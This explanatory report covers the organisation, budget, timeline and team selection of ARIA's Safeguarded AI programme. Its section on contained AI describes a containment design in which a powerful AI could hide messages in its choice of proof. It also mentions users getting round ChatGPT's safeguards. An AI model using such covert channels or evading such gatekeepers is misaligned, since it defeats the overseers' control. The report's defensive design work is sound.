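# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was organised, and how its plan was changed

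## ARIA and the original aim of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it works. The programme has a budget of £59m, began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Its designers wanted to show that people could use very capable AI where mistakes are dangerous, such as in running a power grid, if they required a mathematical proof that whatever the AI produced was safe. Mathematicians, programmers, machine-learning engineers and industrial firms, in separate organisations, had to build parts that fitted together while AI kept changing, so the programme is also a test of a way to organise research.

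### What ARIA is, and what a Programme Director may decide

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA, which legally came into existence in January 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors ARIA, which means that the department passes on its funding and answers to Parliament for it. The government initially committed £800m to the agency.

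*Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), a UK government policy statement that preceded the Act, proposed copying the main features of ARPA (now DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Ministers wanted to adopt its method of funding. The agency hires a technical expert for three to five years, gives that person a budget of many millions, and expects them to buy research from universities and companies in pursuit of a single vision. The government called this person a Programme Manager, though ARIA uses the title Programme Director.

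In the government's description, a Programme Director chooses projects, moves money between them, changes their objectives and milestones, and stops those that no longer fit. In the policy statement's worked example, an engineer who wants to build a flying personal transport device gets £50,000 for a three-month proposal and then £20m over five years, but each of her decisions needs approval from both the director of her technical office and the chief executive. The government left ARIA's leadership to set the actual clearance rules, including whether there would be any peer review. The Act doesn't mention Programme Directors, but it allows ARIA to delegate any of its functions to authorised staff on whatever terms it chooses. Programme Directors therefore act on authority delegated by ARIA, while the chief executive remains personally responsible for the public money.

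Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA, not the government, decides which programmes to run, and people with the relevant technical expertise allocate the funds. A single business case, agreed with the Treasury, covers the agency for its entire first multi-year settlement. Government bodies normally need permission for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", but the agreement exempts ARIA's research if it is novel or contentious but not repercussive. Ministers can still give ARIA binding directions on grounds of national security, and Parliament and the public auditors can also scrutinise the agency.

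All this makes it unusually easy for ARIA to cancel a large piece of work. The law also expressly allows the agency to give extra weight to research with a high risk of failure. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) say that ARIA is expected to achieve only a small fraction of its goals in full. By that standard, a cancelled project is no embarrassment. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a cancellation alone about whether the original plan was any good.

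### From opportunity space to funding calls

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, described ARIA's procedure in a 2024 interview, the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. ARIA recruits a Programme Director before it settles on a programme. The new director defines an "opportunity space", an area smaller than a scientific subfield that looks neglected, ripe for progress and important if it works out, then makes a much more specific bet within it, which becomes the programme. ARIA calls for proposals on the different parts of the programme and makes grants to the people and teams it picks, whom it calls Creators. It does no research in-house. ARIA also funds "seeds", small awards within an opportunity space that can explore ideas outside the main programme. ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* gives a ceiling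 of £500,000 for these awards.

Safeguarded AI was Dalrymple's programme within his opportunity space, mathematics for safe AI. The space also includes several lines of theory unrelated to proofs about power grids.

The programme thesis comes between the opportunity space and the funding calls. It is a public document, which its author expects to revise, that states what the programme is for, why it might work and how ARIA plans to divide the work. The author has to argue that success would change people's idea of what is possible or valuable, that the social and economic returns could be massive, and that nobody is likely to do the work without ARIA. Dalrymple held a first workshop in December 2023, published version 1.0 in February 2024 and asked for criticism. The revised text, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), records what he changed in response. For example, readers had worried that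 the tools might be of no use to industry, so he moved the funding call for work on applications from last to second. The document ends with a short list of unresolved questions, including whether the team could attract strong enough machine-learning people to the UK.

Three people were most important to the programme at the start. David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", was Programme Director. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, he had spent five years on the idea that mathematics could guarantee trustworthy AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, joined as Scientific Director. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded and led PIBBSS, an initiative for interdisciplinary research on AI risk, was Technical Specialist.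 All three, along with fourteen other researchers, had already signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that set out the general approach.

### Contained AI and the gatekeeper

That paper's argument starts from a weakness of testing. Developers check a model by asking it questions, or by paying skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour. They learn much less from finding no problem than from finding one, because the questions they tried are a tiny sample of what users will try. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months and whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted a statement that covers every situation in some large class, including those that nobody has tried.

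Nobody knows how to prove such a thing about a chatbot that will answer any question. Dalrymple proposed instead to ask for proofs about narrower systems, and to have a powerful AI build those systems. In the interview he said he meant AI that is too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let people talk to, but not so clever that containing it would be hopeless.

In his scheme, the powerful AI would run on hardware and an operating system proven to let information in and out only through permitted channels. Its operators would give it a precisely stated problem with one best solution, and it would have to return that solution with a proof that it was correct and unique. A simple program inside the container would check the proof and then release only the solution. The proof would stay inside because a proof can be written in many ways, and the AI could hide a message in its choice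 among them. Requiring a unique solution serves the same purpose, since it leaves the AI almost no freedom to choose its output.

The container's output is a special-purpose system, such as a controller for one kind of machinery. Dalrymple expected it to have a large neural network that does the job well, a much smaller backup controller that does it cautiously, and a gatekeeper. Before each action by the large network, the gatekeeper computes the chance that the action would lead to a state from which the backup could not recover. If the chance is too high, the backup takes over. The v1 thesis also uses "gatekeeper" more loosely than the interview does, for the whole workflow of modelling, proving and training. In both senses, an AI's action has to pass a check against a mathematical model and a safety requirement before anyone relies on it.

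### A small example: balancing a grid

Electricity grids were a favourite case of Dalrymple's. In the interview he put the cost of keeping British supply and demand in balance at about £3bn a year, against roughly half a billion ten years earlier, and he blamed the growth of renewable power. Better timing in the charging and discharging of batteries would help, but grid operators have good reason not to hand those decisions to an AI that nobody can vouch for. Suppose, then, that someone wants a neural network to control the batteries. (The figures in what follows are invented for illustration.)

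The *world model* is a set of equations describing the relevant part of the world: how the grid's frequency responds when supply and demand differ, how fast the batteries charge and discharge, and how large the errors in forecasts of sunshine and demand tend to be. Some uncertainties, such as forecast errors, have probabilities attached. For others, such as how many households will install solar panels next spring, the modeller may only be willing to give a range. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that kept these two kinds of uncertainty separate, because he feared that a powerful AI would exploit any false precision in the model.

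The *safety specification* is a statement about that model. It might require that, from any plausible starting condition, the frequency has at most a one in ten thousand chance of leaving the band between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz in the coming year.

The *proof certificate* is evidence that the controller meets the specification, in a form that a small, trusted program can check. In one type, the AI assigns a danger score to every state of the grid at every moment of the year. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any state that the specification forbids, and with the controller in charge it never rises on average from one moment to the next, whatever happens within the ranges that the world model leaves open. If the score starts at 0.0001, the chance of reaching a forbidden state during the year is provably no more than one in ten thousand. Finding such a score for a complicated controller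 may be extremely hard, but checking one is much more routine, which is why Dalrymple was willing to let an untrusted AI search for it.

If the gatekeeper checks the controller every five minutes once it is in use, it will make about 105,000 checks a year. To keep the total risk within one in ten thousand, each check can allow a risk of only about one in a billion. Testing can't establish a risk that low, so it has to be calculated from the model.

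The scheme's main weakness is that the certificate only proves something about the equations. If the equations leave out a way for the grid to fail, the grid can still fail even if the proof is correct. Dalrymple accepted this. He expected large teams to audit the models and specifications piece by piece, much as big software companies have several engineers approve each change to their code, but he didn't expect anyone to read the proofs. He also wanted the running system to raise an alarm when the data stopped matching the model. Writing models that experts can audit is slow, which explains much of the programme's early spending. At the time of the interview, some 57 mathematicians were working on the theory of the modelling language, and Dalrymple described the whole scheme as still mostly theoretical.

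### The two purposes of the v1 thesis

One purpose of the programme was economic. Dalrymple wanted it to produce, by its end, a convincing demonstration that AI could beat existing practice on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Besides grids, he suggested supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. Businesses in these fields could gain a lot from AI but hold back because they can't rely on it. ARIA drew a comparison with nuclear power and passenger aviation, where regulators already expect numerical limits on risk.

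The other, far more ambitious purpose was an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world was well enough defended to go further. Dalrymple argued for it with a simple game-theory model in which two rivals each choose between safeguarded and mainstream AI. Mainstream AI brings greater immediate benefits but a higher risk of catastrophe. If choosing safeguarded AI means giving up too much, each rival prefers to race whatever the other does. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each does best to cooperate provided the other does too, if the sacrifice is small enough. Dalrymple thought it would be small enough if the safeguarded route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

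Future profits are worth less than present ones, so Dalrymple discounted them at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time. At that rate, a rival who accepts about 17% of the normal profit for ten years, and all of it afterwards, keeps about 66% of the total value. Dalrymple guessed that in 2024 people expected the safeguarded route to take 30 years and to yield 3% of the normal profit in the meantime, which would leave about 23%. He hoped that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6%, which would leave about 54%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the shorter wait, since 13 years at 3% would already leave 52%. The case for an agreement therefore depended much more on how soon people thought the method would be ready than on how much money a grid controller could save.

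It also depended on trust. In the interview, Dalrymple said that rivals must be able to tell whether the others are keeping to the agreement, and that each must know that the others understand the danger. Certificates could help with checking compliance, because one country could check another's certificates without relying on its word. But a better-run grid would probably do little to show rivals that the others understand the danger, so the programme could fully achieve its economic purpose without much advancing its international one.

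### What the plan assumed about AI

Both purposes were based on expectations about how fast AI would improve and who would have access to it. Dalrymple stated some of these expectations in the thesis and others in the interview, and one has to be inferred from how the plan was structured.

- There would be enough time. The thesis asks for safety "within a time frame that is short enough (<15 years)". In the interview Dalrymple's median guess for the period of dangerous but containable AI was six or seven years, if nobody slowed down, and he stressed how uncertain he was. Even his hopeful estimate for the safeguarded route was ten years. Work could begin before that period did, but the margin was thin.
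- The programme's own researchers would be able to get hold of a leading model and alter it. The plan "involves forking a frontier model and fine-tuning" it in several ways, which is impossible for anyone who can only send questions to a company's servers.
- AI would soon be good enough to help experts write world models. The thesis envisages "human-level or near-human-level AI 'copilots'" working under human supervision.
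- The work could proceed in sequence. Dalrymple expected the theory to take about a year and a usable implementation two more, with most of the machine learning towards the end and a demonstration around 2028. A schedule like that presumes that the early stages will still be worth having when the later ones begin.
- General-purpose models would not learn to write the necessary proofs and models without special training. Dalrymple doesn't say this outright, but reserving a large grant for such training makes much less sense otherwise. It was probably the shakiest of the lot, even in 2024. He remarked himself that AI was then improving fastest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can mark the answers, and a formal proof is about the easiest thing there is for a computer to mark.

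AI advanced faster than the plan had allowed for, and in 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. It had rewritten the rest by May 2026, when it published version 2.0 of the thesis.

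## How the work was divided into technical areas

Dalrymple divided Safeguarded AI into three technical areas, each aimed at an objection he anticipated in the 2024 thesis. One was that nobody can state precisely what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Teams in the tooling area had to answer this by building software in which engineers with no special mathematical training could write models and safety specifications. Another was that an AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete with ordinary AI. In response, the machine-learning area had to produce a controller for a large, complicated system, with a proven limit on the controller's risk and better performance than uncertified rivals, at least in simulation. The third was that businesses would buy mainstream AI anyway, so the applications area had to end with a real organisation using a safeguarded system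 in its daily work.

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile, but the teams in each area needed things from the other two.

### What each area was to produce

The tooling area had four parts. The theory teams had to design the language in which everyone else would write world models, safety specifications, descriptions of neural-network controllers and proof certificates. Scientists in different fields use notations that don't combine. A power engineer may write differential equations, while an epidemiologist may prefer a Markov process, in which a system jumps between states with given probabilities. Dalrymple wanted one language that could express all of these and combine them, because dangers can involve several fields at once. In his example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes demand on the power grid.

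Dalrymple listed many other wishes in the call for theory proposals. A small change to one component should require only a small change to the proof about the whole system, so that an engineer who updates the model of one type of battery doesn't have to redo the proof for the entire grid. The language should also handle a neural network of 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. He expected to fund 10 to 16 teams, none of which had to address the whole list, and hoped that their work would converge on a single "dissertation-length" definition under one lead author. His model of success was Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of relational databases, which led to the language SQL.

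The backend teams would turn that definition into professional software. Dalrymple wanted them to build a store that keeps every version of a model, a program that checks whether models are well formed, and a proof checker. Later they would add a connection through which an AI system in training could submit a controller and receive either a pass or an example of how the controller fails. The interface designers would build tools for writing models with an AI assistant, reviewing what the software has proved, and spotting when incoming data no longer fit the model.

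The fourth part, sociotechnical integration, was for economists, lawyers and social scientists. They would study who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and how to reach a decision when the people affected disagree. For example, Dalrymple suggested that they adapt societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use to plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. The researchers would give some of their results to the backend and interface teams as algorithms, and others to the machine-learning organisation, which could write new decision-making rules into its bylaws. They could also look for weaknesses in that organisation's governance.

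The machine-learning area was to consist of one new non-profit organisation, which would adapt leading AI models to four objectives, including helping experts write world models and training controllers. It needed a language and a proof checker from the tooling area and realistic problems from the applications area, and it would supply the AI needed to make the tools useful.

The applications teams would begin by studying one field, such as energy or transport, and finding out what its customers needed. They would then write a series of increasingly difficult test problems by hand, starting with trivial ones. Dalrymple planned to use these problems as benchmarks for the entire programme, so the applications teams would write the tests for the machine-learning organisation's work as well as use its products. In a second phase, a few teams would build something that a customer could deploy.

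All of these teams would have worked on the battery controller from the grid example. The theory teams would work out one notation for both the equations for the grid's frequency and the range of guesses about new solar panels. The backend teams would write the program that stores this model and checks the certificate, and the interface designers would make the screen where a grid engineer corrects the model. Sociotechnical researchers would ask who is entitled to decide that a one in ten thousand chance of leaving the frequency band is acceptable. The machine-learning organisation would train the controller and the AI that searches for the danger score. An applications team would provide the data, the customer and the existing method that the controller has to outperform.

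### Early changes to the structure

Dalrymple's original division was slightly different. When ARIA opened the theory call in April 2024, the machine-learning area had four sub-areas: AI that helps write models, AI that searches for proofs, the training of controllers, and sociotechnical questions. Dalrymple changed this in the revised thesis, which is labelled v1.1 in its heading but V1.2 in ARIA's file name.

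Dalrymple removed the boundaries within machine learning because he expected to fund all of it through a single award to one major research effort. Instead, he listed four technical objectives and left the recipient to divide its staff and money among them. He also loosened what would count as a guarantee. At first he had wanted bounds on risk that are certain to hold. The revised plan also allowed estimates that are only sure to become accurate as computing time grows without limit, provided that the system looks for worst cases.

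The technical work may not have required a single award. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple still noted that most of the machine-learning tasks "can be decoupled". In April 2025, however, Dalrymple told applicants that the four objectives depended on one another and shouldn't be tackled separately or in sequence. If the tasks were separable, ARIA could have spread them over several grants and lost less if one failed. Dalrymple also wanted one organisation for security and governance reasons, which probably mattered more.

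The sociotechnical work moved to the tooling area. Dalrymple considered it part of the groundwork that any application would need, and he expected several academic groups to do it in the open, as in the theory area. The areas also seem to have been divided by how much of the work the public could see. Tooling teams had to release their software under open licences, because Dalrymple wanted rival companies and countries eventually to use it to check one another's claims. Applications teams could keep their work proprietary. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning organisation to work in a secure environment, since its methods could be misused. It would have been awkward to put open academic research on governance in that area, the only secretive one.

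Moving the applications call from last to second was meant to keep the theory teams from finishing their language before anyone had spoken to a grid operator. They might then have discovered too late that it couldn't express what the operator cared about. The early applications teams would have no tools and would draft their models by hand, but their test problems could influence the tools while those were still easy to change.

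The applications call came out in August 2024, three months after the date Dalrymple had announced in April. The sociotechnical call followed in October, and the call for backend and interface teams in February 2025. The machine-learning call came last, in April 2025, although the revised thesis had put machine learning third, ahead of the backend and the interfaces. In August 2024 Dalrymple still expected to open the first machine-learning call that year. This delay mattered more than the one in applications, because by then the backend teams' timetable depended on a machine-learning organisation that did not yet exist.

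### The handovers and their dates

Dalrymple published most of the timetable in the machine-learning call, so that applicants could plan around it. Together with the start date and review point from the call for backend and interface teams, it looks like this:

- **June 2025:** the backend and interface teams start work.
- **Around the end of 2025:** the machine-learning organisation starts work.
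- **May 2026:** the machine-learning organisation signs off the backend and interface teams' initial requirements, which state what their software must do.
- **About June 2026:** ARIA decides whether each backend and interface team should continue.
- **July 2026:** ARIA cuts the application fields to between two and four.
- **September 2026:** the theory teams hand over the full specification of the language to the backend and interface teams.
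- **August or September 2027:** the backend and interface teams finish their software and pass it to the machine-learning organisation, which maintains it from then on.
- **End of 2027:** the applications teams deliver working products or real pilot deployments.

The backend and interface teams would have worked for roughly the first half of their first year without the machine-learning organisation, which had to approve their requirements. That organisation would then have had about five months to recruit staff, choose its methods and work out what it needed from other people's software. In February 2025, Dalrymple had said the backend would be linked to machine learning at "a later stage", after the teams had gathered requirements from the theorists. Two months later, the machine-learning organisation's approval was a milestone for the initial documents. ARIA planned to judge the backend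 teams after twelve months on how well they had collected requirements, so a good team could have lost its funding because of a late or careless sign-off.

The schedule around the September 2026 handover was also tight. The backend and interface teams had to settle their initial requirements four months before they received the complete language, working from drafts and conversations with the theorists. After the handover, they had about a year to implement the final version. The second round of theory funding was due to end in the same month as the handover, when programmers would begin to find gaps and contradictions in the specification. The published plan included no money for theorists to answer questions after that, though some might well have done so anyway.

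The dates for the interfaces don't quite agree. Dalrymple gave those teams 30 months, so a start in June 2025 would take them to about December 2027, but in the later timetable they finish in August or September, along with the backend, which had 27 months. The applications schedule also changed or gained a stage. In August 2024 Dalrymple intended to decide on the second phase in early 2026, and the first awards were to end that March, so a final cut in July would leave an unexplained gap of at least three months.

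Applications teams could start their second phase with prototypes, but they would have the finished software for only the last three or four months of the programme. ARIA's grant to the machine-learning organisation would end when the programme did. Maintaining the code would then depend on money from elsewhere, which is one reason it mattered whether the organisation could continue after the programme.

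ARIA planned to coordinate the teams through workshops about every three months, where they could agree on formats for exchanging information. Dalrymple also planned a confidential survey twice a year to find out whether theory teams were using each other's results. This is a sensible check, because mathematicians can produce many good papers without agreeing on a common language. The survey would reveal problems well before September 2026, but it could not make up for a missing machine-learning organisation.

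### Where the £59m was to go

The sums in ARIA's funding calls account for nearly all of the budget. Dalrymple announced up to £3.5m for the first year of theory work and an estimated £1.9m for a second phase. Dalrymple allotted £14.2m to the backend and interfaces together. The sociotechnical call offered £3.4m, and Dalrymple planned another £1m to study the social effects of the finished systems. Dalrymple also allotted £1m to help up to five machine learning teams write full proposals and £18m to the winner. ARIA kept the £18m figure when it opened the competition for that grant.

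The applications figure is less certain. Dalrymple put the first phase at £5.4m and the second at £8.4m in the summary of the call, but later in the same document the second phase is £8.2m. The table uses the lower figure.

| Part of the programme | First award | Later award | Total | Share of £59m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theory | £3.5m | £1.9m | £5.4m | 9% |
| Backend and interfaces | £14.2m | none | £14.2m | 24% |
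| Sociotechnical integration | £3.4m | £1.0m | £4.4m | 7% |
| Machine learning | £1.0m | £18.0m | £19.0m | 32% |
| Applications | £5.4m | £8.2m | £13.6m | 23% |
| Not explained by the calls | | | £2.4m | 4% |

The shares are rounded, so they add up to 99%. The £18m grant is about 31% of the budget, more than ARIA planned to spend on either the backend and interfaces or all the applications teams. The four parts of the tooling area total £24m, or about 41%.

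With the higher applications figure, the unexplained remainder falls from £2.4m to £2.2m. A gap of 4% is too small to suggest that a whole area is missing from the calculation. ARIA may have kept the money for workshops, running costs or contingencies. It may also have been meant for a separate call that Dalrymple mentioned in August 2024, which would be open to work on proving software correct, but he didn't say which budget would pay for it. These figures are planned sums and upper limits, not actual spending, and the first applications figure includes VAT where it applies.

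ARIA intended to award about £29m, or half the programme's money, only after seeing the results of an earlier phase or after the technology had taken shape. Machine learning was the extreme case, since ARIA could drop the organisation doing that work after spending £1m of £19m. The backend and interface teams, which were due to rely on that organisation, would instead receive awards for the full 27 or 30 months, subject to a review after twelve.

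### Working in parallel or in sequence

The areas were better run in parallel mainly because it saved time. If ARIA had finished each stage before starting the next, two years of theory from September 2024 would have ended in September 2026. The 27 months for the backend would then have taken the programme to December 2028, two years of machine learning to December 2030, and the roughly 17 months between the choice of application fields and the final delivery to the spring of 2032. This exaggerates the delay a little, because the backend teams would have wasted less of their first year if the language had already existed. But even a much more efficient sequence would have finished years after the end of 2027, and would have outlasted the three to five years for which an agency like ARIA expects to employ a Programme Director.

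Overlapping the work also helps teams catch mistakes sooner. For example, an applications team may find that a grid operator needs a guarantee about the next hour, not the next year, and the theorists can respond while the language is still a draft. In a strict sequence, the theorists would have finished before the applications team learned this. The speed of AI progress was another reason to avoid doing the work in a long series of stages.

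The drawback is that teams have to build for partners who don't exist yet. In April 2025, Dalrymple warned that ARIA "may choose to fund zero teams" in machine learning if none was convincing enough. Yet in the same document he made the prospective winner of that funding responsible for approving the backend and interface requirements and for maintaining the finished code, and he named no substitute for either job. Two of the three dated handovers between teams also needed the machine-learning organisation, the exception being the handover of the theorists' specification.

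When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area later in 2025, some teams therefore lost more than others. The theory teams lost little, because they could still write a language and give it to the backend teams. The backend teams lost a client whose needs partly defined their success, along with the future maintainer of their code. The interface designers could no longer expect to use the programme's own AI assistants, and some sociotechnical researchers lost the organisation whose governance they might have examined. The applications teams had been preparing test problems for AI that nobody in the programme would now build, and the few teams that reached the second phase would have to find their AI elsewhere.

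Some of this was recoverable. The tooling software was to be open, so anyone could take over its maintenance, and the applications teams' handwritten models and knowledge of their customers would be useful with any company's AI. General-purpose models could also do part of the missing work if they became good enough. But ARIA still needed people to approve the requirements and commit to maintaining the code for years. It could easily have named a stand-in from the start, such as a panel of applications and backend engineers with authority to approve the requirements if no machine-learning organisation appeared. Instead it had to redesign the tooling area. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA presented the redesigned area as four guiding questions, with fleets of AI agents as the users of the tools.

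## How research teams were selected and funded

Dalrymple chose teams for the tooling and applications areas through four open competitions, which ARIA launched between April 2024 and February 2025. Universities, companies, charities and individuals could apply. The competitions offered £26.5m in first awards for projects lasting from about one year to two and a half years. ARIA used much the same review rules in the separate competition for the £18m machine-learning grant.

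### From the call to the contract

Under ARIA's standard procedure (ARIA, 2024), applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA tells them whether a full proposal is worth writing. Dalrymple dropped this step for the theory call and allowed more time for the proposal instead. The other three calls also had a single stage. Proposals for sociotechnical work, applications, or either the software backend or its interfaces could run to four pages, and software proposals covering both could run to seven. Applicants had seven to eleven weeks to write, and could expect an answer four to seven weeks after the deadline.

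Short proposals save unsuccessful applicants a lot of wasted work. But the software awards would average at least £2.4m each, which is a lot of money to commit on the basis of a seven-page proposal.

Theorists had to pick a problem that might plausibly turn out to be essential, and state the theorems they would have proved if the project succeeded. Dalrymple didn't want them to claim a complete solution. They also had to compare two or three approaches. Dalrymple's ideal answer would describe three variations on a new idea, show why one was worse, and leave the choice between the other two open.

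ARIA's staff check each applicant's identity, look for national security risks and conflicts of interest, and reject proposals that break the format rules. A technical member of staff then removes proposals outside the call's scope, and the Programme Director reviews these decisions. If the Programme Director has, or might appear to have, a conflict of interest, they never see the proposal and another Programme Director leads its evaluation.

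Conflicts of interest were likely in the theory call because the field is small. A mathematician who wrote about one of the programme's gatherings in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) found it remarkable how many of Britain's applied category theorists were involved. (Category theory is an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine.) Anyone qualified to review a proposal had a good chance of being an applicant or an applicant's colleague.

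The remaining proposals go to the Programme Director and at least three other experts, two of whom must come from outside ARIA. They judge whether the project would add something unique to the programme, whether it differs from work that others already fund, and whether its tasks, team, costs and timetable make sense. They also consider ethical and legal risks, the applicants' knowledge of the problem and motivation to solve it, and the benefit to the UK. In the later calls, Dalrymple normally required more than half of the spending and staff time to be in the UK, but he could make exceptions for foreign teams that would help the programme.

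The reviewers meet the Programme Director to discuss every proposal. Dalrymple could then invite shortlisted applicants to a video call to settle open questions. For the software call, he set aside two days for these interviews, starting three days after the planned review date. He then had to choose the set of projects he thought would best serve the programme and defend it at a formal selection meeting inside ARIA. The chief executive had to approve the selection.

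Winners first had a one-hour call with Dalrymple. ARIA allowed up to eight weeks from the announcement for financial and legal checks and for agreeing the tasks, milestones and budget. Winners could negotiate the tasks, milestones and budget, but they had to accept ARIA's standard terms. The software teams were due to hear the result on 7 May 2025 and start in early June, which was optimistic because contracts that took the full eight weeks would not be signed until July.

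Once work began, Creators reported briefly on progress and costs every quarter. ARIA also expects its Programme Directors to use one-to-one meetings to follow each project. A theory team that found it had chosen the wrong problem could switch to another after discussing the change with Dalrymple, and probably with other teams.

### Choosing a set of projects

Dalrymple was funding parts of a single system, so the value of each proposal depended on which others he chose. Ranking proposals by average score doesn't account for this, because it treats each one separately.

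Suppose, as an invented example, that he can afford two theory projects. Proposals A and B impress all their reviewers but would develop much the same language for describing probabilities. Proposal C has one enthusiastic review and two unsupportive ones, but it is the only proposal to work on checking proof certificates. If he ranks the proposals by average score, he funds A and B, and the programme has two similar languages and no way to check a proof. Choosing a portfolio lets him fund A and C instead, so that the programme covers both areas.

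ARIA wrote its rules to allow this. It expects proposals to "spike", meaning to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. Reviewers base their overall score on the whole proposal rather than adding or averaging their marks for each criterion, and no single reviewer can reject a proposal or guarantee its success. Proposal C would fail at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, another British public funder, which rejects any application with two or more unsupportive reviews without giving the applicant a chance to respond (AHRC, 2025). Innovate UK, the government's agency for business innovation, may take a portfolio approach like ARIA's and spread its money across different areas, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*.

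The drawback is that a lot depends on one person's overall view. Most of the themes Dalrymple suggested to theorists came from category theory or probability, and he warned that he was unlikely to fund anything that clashed with a probabilistic or causal approach to modelling. He also promised to consider very different ideas if applicants argued for them well. The people at the selection meeting and the chief executive could probably catch favouritism or careless reasoning, but they would have found it much harder to notice that a useful branch of mathematics was missing.

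Rejected applicants may not learn why they were turned down. In one FAQ, ARIA offers feedback ranging from general themes to individual comments, but in another it says it can't give any.

### Money and decision points

The four competitions compare as follows:

| Call | First awards | Awards expected | Awards made | Duration | Decision point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m | 10–16 | 22 | About 12 months | March 2025: whether to fund a second phase |
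| Backend and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | At least 2 | 27 months (backend), 30 months (interfaces) | Go/no-go after 12 months |
| Sociotechnical integration | £3.4m | 2–6 | At least 1 | Up to 18 months | No common date; success criteria for each project |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | About 10 | 9 | 12–15 months | Early 2026: choice of 2–4 teams for a second phase |

Dalrymple funded 22 theory projects, six more than the maximum he had expected. If they shared the advertised £3.5m equally, each received about £160,000, compared with £220,000 to £350,000 under the original plan. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* gives the number of applications teams as nine, which implies an average of £600,000 each.

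The minimum figures for the other two calls are less certain. They come from Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled list of grants, which shows one award each for the backend, the interfaces and sociotechnical work. The list isn't very reliable, since it dates the backend award to September 2024, five months before the call opened. The real totals are probably higher, because Dalrymple planned for at least three software teams and two sociotechnical ones.

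At the software teams' go/no-go point, ARIA could redirect a project, or close it if there was no workable way forward. It would judge the backend teams on their requirements, and the interface teams on whether they had identified, designed and tested a few tools. The interface teams' final success would depend on reviews from the other Creators who used their work.

Software teams faced an easier test than the theorists and applications teams, because they would carry on unless ARIA found a reason to stop them. The theorists and applications teams had to submit new proposals for their second phases and compete with outsiders, so a team could do everything it had promised and still lose its funding. The theorists had only about six months to prove themselves, because contracts were due by early September 2024 and Dalrymple planned to decide on the second phase in March 2025.

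A good argument for treating software teams and mathematicians differently is that a new software team would have to learn everything its predecessor knew about a half-built system, whereas a new mathematician can often start from a published paper. But a software team can collect requirements well and then write bad software, and the 12-month review came too early to detect that.

### Who won the awards

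University researchers led 16 of the 22 theory projects, including three from Italy and Estonia. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, for example, worked on supermartingale certificates, which are built on a danger score like the one in the grid example. His project was therefore very close to the programme's central idea.

David Corfield had no institutional affiliation. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) describes his plan to use category theory to overcome the limits of traditional philosophical formalisms, and to explore causality and several kinds of logic with other theory teams. Stefano Gogioso ran his project from a company, Hashberg Ltd. He worked on tensor contraction, a way of combining large tables of numbers, and its use in verifying neural networks. Another small company, HASH, led an applications project on pharmaceutical supply chains.

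ARIA provides most of the money for Topos Research UK, the British branch of the non-profit Topos Institute. David Jaz Myers led a theory project there. Longterm Wiki also lists a backend award to Topos for CatColab, software for building models collaboratively, which Topos demonstrated at a programme meeting in 2025. Theorists and programmers should find it easier to work together if the same organisation employs them, but ARIA then depends heavily on Topos, whose British branch relies heavily on ARIA.

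Some researchers won funding in more than one call. Nobuko Yoshida of Oxford led a theory project and co-led an applications project with Dave Parker. Dalrymple had told theory applicants that success in one call wouldn't count against them in the others.

ARIA now marks seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. Three of these were among the six led by people outside universities, and four were among the 16 university projects. These numbers are too small to show that outsiders did worse, and "closed" may only mean that a project finished on time.

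### One definition from many teams

Dalrymple started with many theory teams partly because he thought mathematical modelling had split into groups that didn't know one another's ideas. The teams were to explore in the first year and agree on a single definition in the second. Dalrymple didn't appoint the definition's lead author at the start, because he expected the best candidate to stand out during the first year. Applicants who wanted the job could explain in their proposals how they would coordinate the others and write interim drafts.

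Until then, the programme relied mainly on persuasion to get teams to connect their work. At the quarterly workshops, the teams looked for ways to adjust their ideas so that one could use another's results, or so that both offered solutions to the same problem. One team planned either to express other teams' formalisms within its own framework for probability, or to fit its framework into theirs.

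Dalrymple also used the confidential survey to ask how collaborative the Creators found one another. He hoped that their answers, combined with signs of interest from outside the programme, would approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit. A team's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. If a modelling language and a proof checker are worth £10m together and nothing apart, each adds £10m when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, so each is credited with £5m. Two teams that produce interchangeable languages have to split the credit for one, so the measure favours work that complements other teams' work over work that duplicates it.

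Nobody could calculate this for 22 groups of mathematicians, so the survey was a rough substitute. It also gave the teams awkward incentives, because they were rating colleagues who would soon be their rivals for a second phase worth £1.9m, little more than half the first. Confidentiality makes both honest and unfair criticism easier.

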